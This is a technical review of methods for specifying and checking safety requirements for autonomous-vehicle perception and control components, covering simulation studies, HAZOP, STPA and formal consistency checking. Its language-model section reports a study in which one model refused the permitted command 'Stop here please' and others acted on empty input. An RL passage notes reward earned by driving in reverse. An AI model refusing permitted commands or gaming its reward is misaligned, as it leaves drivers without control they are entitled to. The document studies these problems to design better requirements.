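With several kinds of error, the safe combinations form a region, which Singh and colleagues call the safe contour. They suggest finding the limit for each error alone and then sampling combinations within those limits. They also vary errors using guide words such as "more", "late" and "other than". To reduce the number of runs, they leave out impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and objects that could not collide with the vehicle.

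Katz, Corso and colleagues automate the search in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023). Their algorithm counts the safe and failed runs for every combination on a grid. From these counts it calculates a probability distribution for the failure rate, and it accepts a combination once at least 95% of that distribution lies below the limit. With a limit of 0.1, this takes 28 runs if none fail. The algorithm selects combinations that look promising or that it has hardly tried, and it counts each result partly towards neighbouring combinations.

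One test simulated a camera that helps a controller balance a pendulum, with errors in the measured angle and speed. Simulating all 441 combinations of these errors 10,000 times each took 4.41 million runs, while the algorithm found most of the safe combinations in 500 runs. After 2,000 runs, it had accepted two unsafe combinations as safe. A second test simulated a camera that detects approaching aircraft, varying its field of view and how quickly detection worsens with distance. Simulating every combination took 35 million encounters.

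The limits in these tests were lenient, allowing the aircraft system a near mid-air collision in up to 30% of encounters. The same acceptance rule would require about 6 million runs without a failure to check a single combination against the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter with a stopped car. At ten seconds each, those runs would take almost two years on one computer. Singh and colleagues propose a simplified simulator that models only movement and runs such a scenario in a few milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per run, 6 million runs would take 17 hours.

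### What the published simulations found

Piazzoni and colleagues (2020) connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and had it follow another car while the stand-in hid that car for varying periods. Each experiment had at least 30 runs. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

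In another scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road. The component detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes treated the detection as a new object, and Apollo could not then estimate the pedestrian's speed. When this happened in nearly half the images, Apollo did not predict that its path would cross the pedestrian's, and it did not brake. A requirement for perfect detection would not have prevented this collision, so the set also needed a requirement to track the same person from one image to the next.

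The 2023 study fitted error models to Apollo's perception software, using 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes. It compared a camera, a laser scanner, and a full set of sensors in three scenarios, with 500 runs of each combination. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle.

| Scenario | Camera only | Laser scanner | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
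| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the laser scanner did, but located the pedestrian too inaccurately for Apollo to predict the collision. A requirement on detection rate alone would hardly have distinguished between the two sensors. Zero failures in 500 runs shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

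Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, where five other cars had right of way. In 9,661 of them they added one of six kinds of error, such as missed cars, invented cars and delays. Some errors were intermittent, coming and going at random during a run, while permanent errors either lasted for the whole run or did not occur. The average error rate was about 18% in both cases. The published odds imply that the car crashed in 3.0% of runs with intermittent errors and 4.8% of runs with permanent ones, compared with 1.3% when they added no errors. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no statistically significant difference to the odds of a crash, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them.

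The comparisons with error-free runs need caution. Only about 18% of runs in the "permanent" group contained an error, yet the group's average minimum distance was 1.73 metres shorter than the 8.62 metres in error-free runs. If the other 82% had behaved like error-free runs, the average in runs with an error would have had to fall by 9.5 metres, which is impossible because the distance would be negative. Something else must have differed between the groups. The comparison between intermittent and permanent errors is more reliable because the error-injection software was switched on for both.

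*Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Philipp, Qian and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the purpose of writing requirements. The researchers used a prototype planner that had driven in Hamburg to derive limits on tracking and position errors for an oncoming vehicle. These limits apply to one specific scenario, and the researchers recommend the method for a first set of requirements.

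### Requirements on behaviour over time

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If it controls the vehicle directly, a limit on errors per image makes little sense, because a single turn of the wheel is rarely safe or unsafe in itself. The requirements have to describe whole sequences of actions. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS for this purpose in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and call the result AMLAS-RL.

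The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. It must not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps. The third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1", which presumably means it may collide in at most 10% of missions. Since the component controls the whole vehicle, these system-level requirements become the component's AI safety requirements unchanged.

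Imrie and colleagues simulate only the trained component, but engineers could check the requirements earlier with a scripted vehicle that just meets them. In 1,000 missions, it could collide 100 times and fail to arrive another 300 times. According to the hazard analysis, recovering a damaged vehicle puts people at risk, so the team would have to decide whether 100 recoveries were acceptable. The scripted vehicle could also spend 19 steps in one unsafe zone, leave it briefly and spend 19 in the next. The analysis found that about 20 steps in total could endanger the goods, but the requirement does not specify that steps from separate visits are added together.

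| Test of the trained vehicle | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but misses the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise revising the training and test plans. The evidence for general compliance is weak. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true rate of 57%. The second requirement limits the steps spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test result is an average across missions. A vehicle that spent 5 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and 26 on the other half would have the same average of 15.5 and break the limit half the time.

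They also translated the requirements into formulas for a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome. The printed formulas swap the codes for arrival and collision, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the text. If it were also in the software, simulating a scripted vehicle with known behaviour would reveal it immediately.

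Imrie and colleagues point out that a component may also earn its reward in an undesirable way, for example by always driving in reverse, which might damage the goods. None of the three requirements forbids this. A scripted vehicle would reveal the omission only if someone thought to make it drive in reverse.

### How far to trust the result

The simulator has to reproduce whatever determines the outcome. In the invented example, the worst pattern of four misses in 20 images leaves a margin of 0.6 metres at a braking rate of 5 m/s². If the real car braked at only 4.8 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h. Realistic images matter less. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulation does not need them as long as the planner receives the same distribution of errors as on the road.

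Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, which nobody can check before that system exists. An error model used to check requirements, however, does not have to resemble any real component, because a supplier may deliver anything the requirements allow. The simulated movement of the vehicle and behaviour of other road users still need checking against measurements. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares simulated stop-sign detection with two real drives in which a person partly hid the sign, and finds similar late detections. It concludes that the simulations accurately reflect real conditions, but two drives can show only that the same kind of failure occurs, not that it occurs at the same distance or rate.

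Engineers can also leave out a whole kind of error. The 2023 error models never add nonexistent objects, so no number of runs could have shown that the requirements lacked a limit on false detections. Nascimento and colleagues include nonexistent cars, and Singh and colleagues' guide words help engineers think of other errors. Even for known errors, evidence about their duration is scarce. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether a performance target for a laser-based detector still applies under new conditions. Counting individual frames usually gave a clear answer, but counting whole recorded sequences almost never did.

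An error that is tolerable in one scenario may be dangerous in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) gives the example of a planner that drives from camera images and still stops correctly at a noise level of 70, but may fail at 30 when it has to steer closely around a parked car. A single limit of 50 would be too strict for stopping and too lax for steering around the car. Adding hazards does not necessarily make a scenario harder. In the 2023 study, the camera-only car came close to a collision less often when there was a slow car as well as a pedestrian, because the camera-only car drove more slowly. *CODEI* (2025) describes a method in which each simulation can add to the perception requirements but not weaken them. The scenarios may still not cover the whole operational design domain.

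The most serious limitation is that the result depends on the planner. The car in the invented example stops tracking an obstacle as soon as the component misses it in one image. The system in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tracks an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. With that rule, the car in the example would keep braking even if the component missed the obstacle in nine of every ten images, provided it first detected the obstacle within eight images. The tolerable miss rate would rise from 20% to 90%. But the car would also brake for a full second after a single false detection, so the limit on false detections might have to be stricter.

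The planner may also be the cause of a crash. In one of the 2020 scenarios, Apollo failed to deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the road even when the stand-in for perception made little or no error, so tightening the perception requirements would not have helped.

*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) proposes requirements that do not depend on a particular planner. It treats an object as relevant if the minimum rules of safe behaviour, which any planner must follow, require a reaction to it. These requirements still apply when the planner changes, but they may be stricter than a good planner needs. The alternative is to record the planner's version and behaviour as assumptions in the trace link and repeat the simulation whenever they change, which may take only a night with a fast simulator and scripted scenarios.

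## Finding what the requirements leave out

Hawkins's robustness requirement for stop signs covers stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. It does not include snow, so a team could test a detector in every combination of the listed conditions and satisfy the requirement without testing it in snow.

Completeness can only be judged against a list or model. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), MIT safety researcher Leveson points out that the only complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself. She aims instead for a "sufficiently complete" specification, which separates acceptable from unacceptable designs in the respects that matter. For safety, the hazard analysis determines those respects. A reviewer can therefore show that every listed hazard, operating condition or failure mode has a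 requirement, but not that the list is complete.

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a standard formula for this relationship:

D, S ⊨ R

R is what people want, such as no collisions with pedestrians. S is the machine's specification, and D is the set of assumptions about the world. The formula means that R follows from D and S together. If the car hits someone even though the machine meets its specification, either S lacks a requirement or D contains a false assumption.

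### What people mean and what they write

Suppose the car is following a lorry that carries stop signs to a building site. SR1 requires the component to detect stop signs on the car's planned path, and these signs are on it. A component that reports them meets the requirement, but the car should not brake for them.

Safety engineers call this difference between intended and specified behaviour a semantic gap. *Safe AI* (2022) attributes such gaps to an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer to machines of decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement. A human driver knows without being told that the signs on the lorry don't apply, but somebody has to write that down when a component takes over the task. The 2021 AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues concludes that in an open environment it is very hard to formalise even a credible set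 of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one.

The people who know the missing requirements may also never meet. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements are scattered across regulations, safety cases, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

When developers notice a gap, they usually add a function to close it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of software that detects sirens and locates their source. Each addition handles one case and makes the vehicle more complex, but other rare cases keep appearing.

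### Partial specifications and the human yardstick

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian completely can still write down things that are true of pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki propose three kinds of partial specification:

- **A sufficient condition** identifies clear cases. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair may not fit this description, so failing the condition proves nothing.
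- **A necessary condition** excludes impossible cases. In their example, a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. They add that this holds only with high likelihood, and a stilt walker at a carnival would be an exception.
- **An invariant** names a change that must not affect the answer. If the component recognises a pedestrian, it must still do so when the figure moves one pixel to the right or when snow lies on the ground.

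Unlike a training set, each of these applies to an unlimited number of images. But a program that checks the sufficient condition must recognise arms and legs, which are as hard to define as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Their adaptation of ISO 26262 therefore combines the strongest available partial specification with requirements on the dataset, and adds a check that the two together adequately cover the range of inputs.

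They also suggest replacing a vague requirement with a stricter one that engineers can define. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian, and detecting obstacles doesn't require a definition of a person. The stricter requirement fails only when the car has to know which obstacle is the person, for example when it can no longer avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human eyesight to decide how much change in an image a component must tolerate. About 2,000 participants tried to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of brightness. The researchers scored each alteration from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1, and estimated how far it could go before people's performance suffered. For frost the limit was 0.84, so a component's accuracy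 must not fall when frost changes the image by 0.84 or less. A program can check such requirements, and none of the 13 image classifiers the researchers tested met them.

That result partly reflects how strict the test is, because it requires 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen at all. If frost left a classifier's accuracy exactly unchanged, the classifier would still pass only about one time in 20. Added noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, by an estimated 0.45 percentage points. To pass, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clear ones. A requirement that allowed a small drop, such as one percentage point, would be easier to meet and to test.

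The measure also needs a separate limit for clear images, since a classifier that recognised only 60% of cars in any weather would otherwise satisfy it. The limits also don't transfer between cameras. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to a set of low-resolution images.

These proposals show that people can write checkable requirements for perception, but not that anyone can write a complete set. Hu and colleagues, for example, started from a published list of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, kept the 954 that concern single images, and ended with eight alterations. They removed every entry that concerns time, because altering a single image cannot represent it.

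### Six ways to look for gaps

Each of the following methods starts from something engineers can list before they design the component.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Guide words | The component's outputs and words such as "missing" and "late" | Possible errors, each of which needs a requirement or a reason why it is harmless |
| Fault tree | One hazardous event and the system architecture | Combinations of failures that cause the event |
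| STPA | Losses to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls what | Unsafe control actions, their causes, and requirements to prevent them |
| Completeness criteria | Inputs, outputs and operating modes | Inputs, delays and modes with no specified response |
| Review of assumptions | The assumptions behind each requirement | Requirements on other parts, monitors, or narrower operating conditions |
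| Domain coverage | Operating conditions, divided into levels | Combinations with no requirement or no data |

### Guide words

Engineers in the process industries developed the guide-word method in the 1970s under the name HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability". Users of the method pair each function of a system with each word on a list and discuss what the combination would mean. The table shows these pairings for the stop-sign component, and its last column gives the requirement in Hawkins's example that limits the error.

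| Guide word | Error | Possible effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No report of a real sign | The car runs the sign | SR1 |
| False | A report of a sign that isn't there | A needless stop and a rear-end collision | SR2 |
| Displaced | A sign in the wrong place | The car obeys a sign for another road | SR3 |
| Late | A correct report after the last safe braking point | The car overshoots the line | None |
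| Persistent | The same error in many successive frames | The object database cannot correct it | None |
| More | Dozens of reports of other kinds of sign | The object database discards the stop sign | None |

The last row comes from a detail in Hawkins's description of the vehicle. The object database has a finite capacity, so it has to merge or discard objects. SR2 limits false stop signs, but no requirement limits false speed-limit signs, and enough of them could push a real stop sign out of the database.

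The lane-centring requirements by Shahbeigi and colleagues cover false, missing, displaced and persistent errors, but set no limit on delay. At 31 m/s, the car travels 15.5 metres in half a second, so a position that was correct when the camera took the picture may be wrong when the controller uses it. The requirements usefully treat false markings differently according to where they appear, because a false marking closer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one further away.

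*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts, and that the number of combinations explodes if they go into too much detail. But a short list of words can miss problems. With only the first five in the table, the analysis would have missed the full database.

### Fault trees and control loops

A fault tree starts from one hazardous event and works down to its causes, joined by "and" and "or". In a simple version for the stop-sign car, the car enters the junction without stopping if the brakes fail or if the decision component has no information about the sign. The decision component lacks that information if the camera component misses the sign and the map doesn't show it. So either a brake failure alone or a missed sign together with a map that omits it can cause the event. The second case shows that the limit on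 missed signs relies on the map, so the map needs a requirement too.

The tree omits the full object database, and a reader may not notice. Leveson describes an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which both novices and experts failed to consider important information that was missing from the fault trees they worked with. In related experiments, people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given no description, because they trusted it to be complete. Reviewers can guard against this by listing possible causes before they look at the tree.

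STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents in which every part may work as specified. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts it with older methods, which engineers developed to predict accidents from the failure of individual components. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, shown here with the stop-sign car:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a collision, and the hazard is entering a junction without stopping.
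2. **Draw the control structure.** The decision component commands the brakes, and the camera component and object database tell it about the road.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon. Here, the decision component might release the brakes before the car has stopped.
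4. **Find out how each could happen.** As the car nears the line, the sign leaves the camera's field of view. The camera component correctly stops reporting it, the database correctly deletes an object that no longer appears, and the decision component correctly proceeds along a road with no stop sign.
5. **Derive requirements.** The database must keep a stop sign until the car has stopped at its line.

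A fault tree built from component failures would probably not contain this scenario, because no component fails in it. The new requirement is also one for the database, so a team that checked only the AI component's requirements for gaps would have missed it.

STPA takes a lot of labour. With ten control actions, four ways for each to be unsafe and five possible causes for each of those, analysts have 200 scenarios to examine, and each additional operating mode may add another 200. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. STPA also produces less detail when a single network turns camera images directly into steering, because, according to *UniSTPA* (2025), the ordinary method treats such a system as one black box. *UniSTPA* proposes a control structure with several layers, so that engineers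 can derive requirements for modules and for stages such as training.

### A response for every input

Some gaps are visible in the structure of the requirements, whatever the component does. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) presents criteria for finding them. The original list had 26 criteria and had grown to about 60 by 2000.

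One way to find missing requirements is to describe the software as a machine that moves between states, such as "driving" and "braking", when certain conditions hold. In every state, the software needs a specified response to every possible input, and to receiving no input for a set time. Together, the conditions for leaving a state must cover everything that can happen. Suppose a component reports a stop sign, and the car must brake if the component's confidence is above 0.8 and ignore the report if it is below 0.5. These requirements don't specify what the car should do when confidence is from 0.5 to 0.8.

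*Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Lutz, puts the criteria of Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues into plain English, as questions that are useful for a learned component. One question is whether the requirements specify the response to a missing input, including how long the software waits and when that wait begins. In Hawkins's vehicle, an image that the pre-processing step rejects could trigger a safe state, but none of the published requirements specifies how many rejected images in a row the vehicle may tolerate. At 20 m/s and ten images a second, the vehicle travels 40 metres during 20 rejected images.

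Leveson also reports that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change of operating mode. A reviewer might therefore consider a car that starts from a parking space 15 metres before a stop sign. The component normally detects the sign when the car is between 80 and 40 metres away from it, but this car never drives through that stretch.

The criteria help less with recognition itself, because a neural network always produces some output and so formally responds to every input.

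### Assumptions that become requirements

Most requirements depend on assumptions that other requirements may not cover. Under AMLAS, developers can turn such an assumption into an additional requirement instead of only recording it. In the lane-centring study, for example, the conventional requirement for the detector applies only when markings are visible, so it does not specify what the car should do when they are not. The 0.94-second limit on extrapolating from earlier markings covers part of that case.

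Bennaceur and colleagues found a similar assumption in a simulated braking system. The goal of detecting every pedestrian depended on the pedestrian being "visible", which nobody had defined. They used a program to generate scenarios from a list of actors, weather conditions and behaviours. The detector consistently missed children, and in moderately thick fog it sometimes detected adults late. SMIRK's inspectors had added size and appearance by reading alone, but the simulations also showed which of these conditions a real detector handled poorly.

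Engineers could turn "visible" into a requirement by defining it as at least 20 pixels tall in the image and no more than half hidden. Pedestrians who don't meet this definition then need some other protection. In fog, for example, engineers could require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a child becomes 20 pixels tall.

Bennaceur and colleagues discard failures that occur outside the intended operating conditions, because they do not violate a requirement. This is sensible, but it can hide a gap. If someone forgot to include fog in the operating conditions, the program would discard every failure in fog. Reviewers should also read the discarded failures and ask whether the car could encounter those conditions.

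Their method needs a trained detector, so for the first version of a component, it finds gaps after design has begun. Developers of the next version, or another team, can use the resulting list of conditions before they begin design.

### The stop-sign conditions table

Hawkins divides the conditions for the stop-sign component into levels:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
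| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | 3 |

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. DR5 requires data for each viable one, and Hawkins explains that completeness concerns all classes of sign. With 43 classes, that makes 74,304 cases. The 52,000 images average 0.7 per case. An average class has about 1,200 images, too few to cover 1,728 combinations even if every image showed a different one.

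Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the number by an amount that depends on how the features are defined. If glare comes only from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, which removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296. If glare can also come from headlights, those 432 stay. Even with 1,296, an average class would have no image for about 40% of the combinations if each image were equally likely to show any of them, and real weather is far less even than that.

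Hawkins reports that the team found too few images with a high level of rain and added synthetic ones. This check covers only one level of one feature. A dataset can have many images of rain, darkness and damaged signs but none of a damaged sign on a rainy night. For the verification data, domain experts suggested some difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Combinatorial coverage, as software testers call it, is a practical compromise between covering single levels and covering all 1,728 combinations. The table contains 183 pairs of levels, such as high fog with severe damage, and about 20 well-chosen images per class can include them all. It also contains 847 sets of three, including every combination of fog, darkness and obscuration, and these need at least 64 images per class. DR5 could require every viable set of three to appear several times, along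 with any larger combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous. The data team could then show that it had met the requirement.

Counting combinations of the features in the table cannot reveal that snow is missing. Hawkins calls the list simplified, so the omission matters little in an example, but a team that copied the table for British roads would leave out snow too. To find such omissions, a reviewer has to compare the table with a list from elsewhere, such as weather records for the roads where the car will drive. The table also omits a scratched or dirty lens, because its features describe only the sign and its surroundings.

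### Partial domains

Shahbeigi and colleagues build up the operational design domain from "partial operational domains" rather than starting from one large table. Engineers first write performance requirements for one simple set of conditions, such as a highway in sunshine. They then change an attribute, such as sun to rain, to create another partial domain, and merge the two. They continue until the merged domains cover everything in the operational design domain that could affect the model. Engineers tag attributes they consider irrelevant instead of deleting them, so that a reviewer can compare the result with the full domain.

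Merging partial domains can hide combinations that nobody has examined. Suppose engineers examine a sunny day, a rainy day and a clear night. The merged description looks complete because it includes both kinds of weather and both kinds of light, but nobody has examined a rainy night. If engineers started from the mildest conditions in the stop-sign table and changed one feature at a time, 16 partial domains would include every level of every feature but cover only 16 of the 1,728 combinations. A reviewer should therefore count how many combinations the partial domains cover.

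In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues apply the idea to cameras in poor condition. They list 22 factors that can degrade an image, divide each into two or three states, and combine the states within each of five groups.

| Group | Factors | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | 5 | 72 |
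| Change over time | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | 4 | 24 |

Each combination defines a partial domain in which the component must meet its performance requirements. The five groups contain 252 combinations in total, which a team could manage. But a scratched lens belongs to one group and low light to another, so no combination includes both. Combining all five groups would give about 81 million combinations. The researchers leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

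The figure of 108 combinations for usage also needs checking. The six factors have 144 combinations, and the researchers remove some because certain factors occur together. They list three such rules for this group: an impact occurs with a misplaced sensor, a change in vehicle dynamics also occurs with a misplaced sensor, and a scratched lens occurs with an obstruction. If each rule means that the first condition never occurs without the second, 70 combinations remain. Applying only the rule about impacts leaves the published 108, and the printed rows include a scratched lens with no obstruction. The larger grid is safer here because a lens can be scratched with nothing else wrong. Every rule that removes rows is an assumption, and a wrong one leaves real conditions without a requirement.

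The list also leaves out factors that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, on the grounds that they don't alter the picture. Dropped frames can still cause a long gap in detection, so they need a requirement elsewhere. The list does include extreme temperature, which affects the camera. The lane-centring study uses ambient temperature as its example of an attribute that engineers might exclude as irrelevant. Because they would have tagged it, a reviewer who had read both lists could reconsider whether temperature is relevant.

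### Language models in vehicles

A language model that takes spoken commands can receive almost any sentence and produce almost any text, unlike a stop-sign detector, which can receive an unlimited variety of images but produce only boxes and labels. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models with Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech-recognition program transcribes what the driver says, a language model chooses a script, and the script controls the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands to each model, ten each for highway, junction and parking. Newer models have since replaced all four, but requirements for a newer model would have to cover the same cases.

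| What happened | What the requirements need to specify |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please" | Which commands the system must always obey |
| The transcript of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a left lane change | The response to an empty or garbled transcript |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 103 seconds to answer | A time limit, and what the car does when it expires |
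| All four models responded to "Please speed up" with a left lane change | The correct action for each command |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest model, taking an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to action and at most 4.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 64 metres in 4.6 seconds.

The models' choices matched those of a simple keyword program for 57% to 70% of the commands. Feakins and colleagues stress that this measures agreement, not correctness. For example, all four models and the keyword program chose a left lane change in response to "Please speed up", so the models counted as matching. A requirement for 95% agreement with this program would therefore count copied mistakes as successes.

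Engineers can restrict part of the language model's output by accepting only scripts from a fixed list, and could then apply guide words to each script. They could also send "stop" through a separate keyword rule, so that a refusal or delay in the model could not block it. But they cannot forbid all refusals, because the model ought to refuse a command to overtake on a blind bend. The requirements have to separate commands the car must obey, those it must refuse and those it should ask about.

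ISO/PAS 8800 touches on this under "value alignment", which it defines as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect of the system. According to Feakins and colleagues, it gives the subject only a few short sections. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework and a specification of values, but a carmaker still has to decide what the values imply for a particular command. The carmaker also usually buys a general-purpose model from the company that trained it and has no control over the training data.

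People can say things that a fixed list of scripts doesn't include. When the driver remarked that "the front vehicle is weird", without asking the car to do anything, three of the four models moved to the right lane and the fourth adjusted the speed.

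## Finding requirements that conflict, by arithmetic and by formal analysis

Each requirement that a team adds to close a gap may conflict with an existing one. Some conflicts are between two numbers, and engineers can find them by arithmetic. Others arise only when certain events coincide, such as when a stop sign appears in an image too dark to use, and nobody may think of the combination. Engineers find these by translating the requirements into logical formulas and having a program search for a situation in which no output satisfies all of them.

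### Two limits on missed pedestrians

PER-2 and PER-4, two requirements for the simulated pedestrian-braking system SMIRK, look like the same standard expressed in different ways. PER-2 lets the component miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. (PER-1 extends this limit to 80 metres if "accuracy" means the share of pedestrians found, as the testers assumed.) PER-4 requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

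Suppose the component misses 7% of images, independently of one another. The probability of at most one miss in five images is:

0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.958

About 4.2% of sequences therefore contain two or more misses, more than four times the limit in PER-4. To meet PER-4, the component could miss at most about 3.3% of images, less than half the figure in PER-2. Even the looser limit of 3% of sequences, given in the table of test results, would require a miss rate of at most about 5.8%.

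The two requirements don't contradict each other, since a detector that misses 3% of images at random meets both. PER-4 doesn't make PER-2 superfluous either, because the miss rate it allows depends on how the misses are spread:

| Pattern of misses | Highest miss rate that PER-4 allows |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, one in every five images | About 20% |
| Independent | About 3.3% |
| Each pedestrian either always or never detected | About 1% |

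The mismatch is still harmful because people plan with the number they see. A data team that aims for 7% will probably collect too few difficult images to reach 3.3%. Borg and colleagues publish a matrix that links SMIRK's requirements to its data requirements. It links PER-1 to five data requirements and PER-2 to one, but marks PER-4, the stricter limit, as unrelated to the data. The lane-centring thresholds have a similar flaw, since one is based on independent errors and another on errors that persist.

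ML-1 is harder to reconcile with a permitted miss rate, because it requires the component to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the time to collision is below four seconds. Read literally, this rules out the misses that PER-2 allows, up to seven in a hundred. The two requirements are logically consistent, since a perfect detector would satisfy both. But no trained detector is perfect, so no real component could meet ML-1 as written. Borg and colleagues present the performance requirements as refinements of ML-1, so they presumably meant ML-1 to apply within those error limits. Adding "within the limits set by PER-1 to PER-5" would make this clear. The word "valid" also needs a definition, or a supplier could dismiss any scenario in which the component fails as invalid.

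### Writing requirements as formulas

Temporal logic describes how statements that are either true or false change over a series of steps, such as successive camera images. It needs only a few symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G a | a is true now and at every later step |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| a U b | b becomes true at some step, and a is true until then |
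| a → b | If a is true, b is true |
| a & b, a \| b, !a | a and b; a or b; not a |

Here are three invented requirements for a stop-sign component whose pre-processing step can reject poor images:

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever a stop sign is ahead, the component shall report it. | G(sign → report) |
| 2 | The component shall never report a sign from a rejected image. | G(rejected → !report) |
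| 3 | After reporting a sign, the component shall keep reporting it until the car reaches the line. | G(report → (report U line)) |

A set of requirements is **satisfiable** if at least one history of inputs and outputs meets them all. These three are satisfiable because they all hold when the road has no signs, no images are rejected, and the component reports nothing.

A requirement is **vacuous** if its condition can never occur, so that any component meets it. SMIRK's car and pedestrian never approach each other at more than 85 km/h, so a requirement that applied only above 90 km/h would be vacuous. A vacuous requirement often means that someone mistyped a number or misunderstood the operating conditions.

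A set of requirements is **realisable** if some component could meet all of them for any inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. The three requirements above are not realisable. If a sign is ahead and the image is rejected, the component must report the sign under requirement 1 and must not report it under requirement 2. Requirement 3 causes a second problem, because "a U b" is true only if b eventually happens. If the car turns into a driveway before reaching the line, the component breaks requirement 3 whatever it does.

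An engineer could limit requirement 1 to images that have not been rejected, and let the obligation in requirement 3 end when an image is rejected or continue if the car never reaches the line. These changes make the set realisable, but it still has no limit on false reports. The car would also have no information about signs in rejected images, so the technical safety concept needs a requirement for that case.

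### Why checking consistency was not enough

Early tools checked for simpler faults. *Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer et al., 1996) describes a program that checks requirements written as tables in a notation called SCR (Software Cost Reduction). It checks for coverage (some row applies in every situation) and disjointness (two conflicting rows never apply at once). Requirements that specify no response for a component when confidence is between 0.5 and 0.8 would fail the coverage check. The program found a significant number of errors in a medium-sized specification from a real project, and Heitmeyer and colleagues judged it much cheaper than having people do the same checks. They also expected the tool and an inspection together to find more errors than either alone.

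*Proving the Shalls*, by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, describes work at the avionics company Rockwell Collins on the rules by which an aircraft's flight guidance system switches between modes. The team translated several hundred "shall" statements about these rules into formal properties by hand, built a formal model of the rules, and tried to prove that the model satisfied every property. They found numerous errors in both the original requirements and the model.

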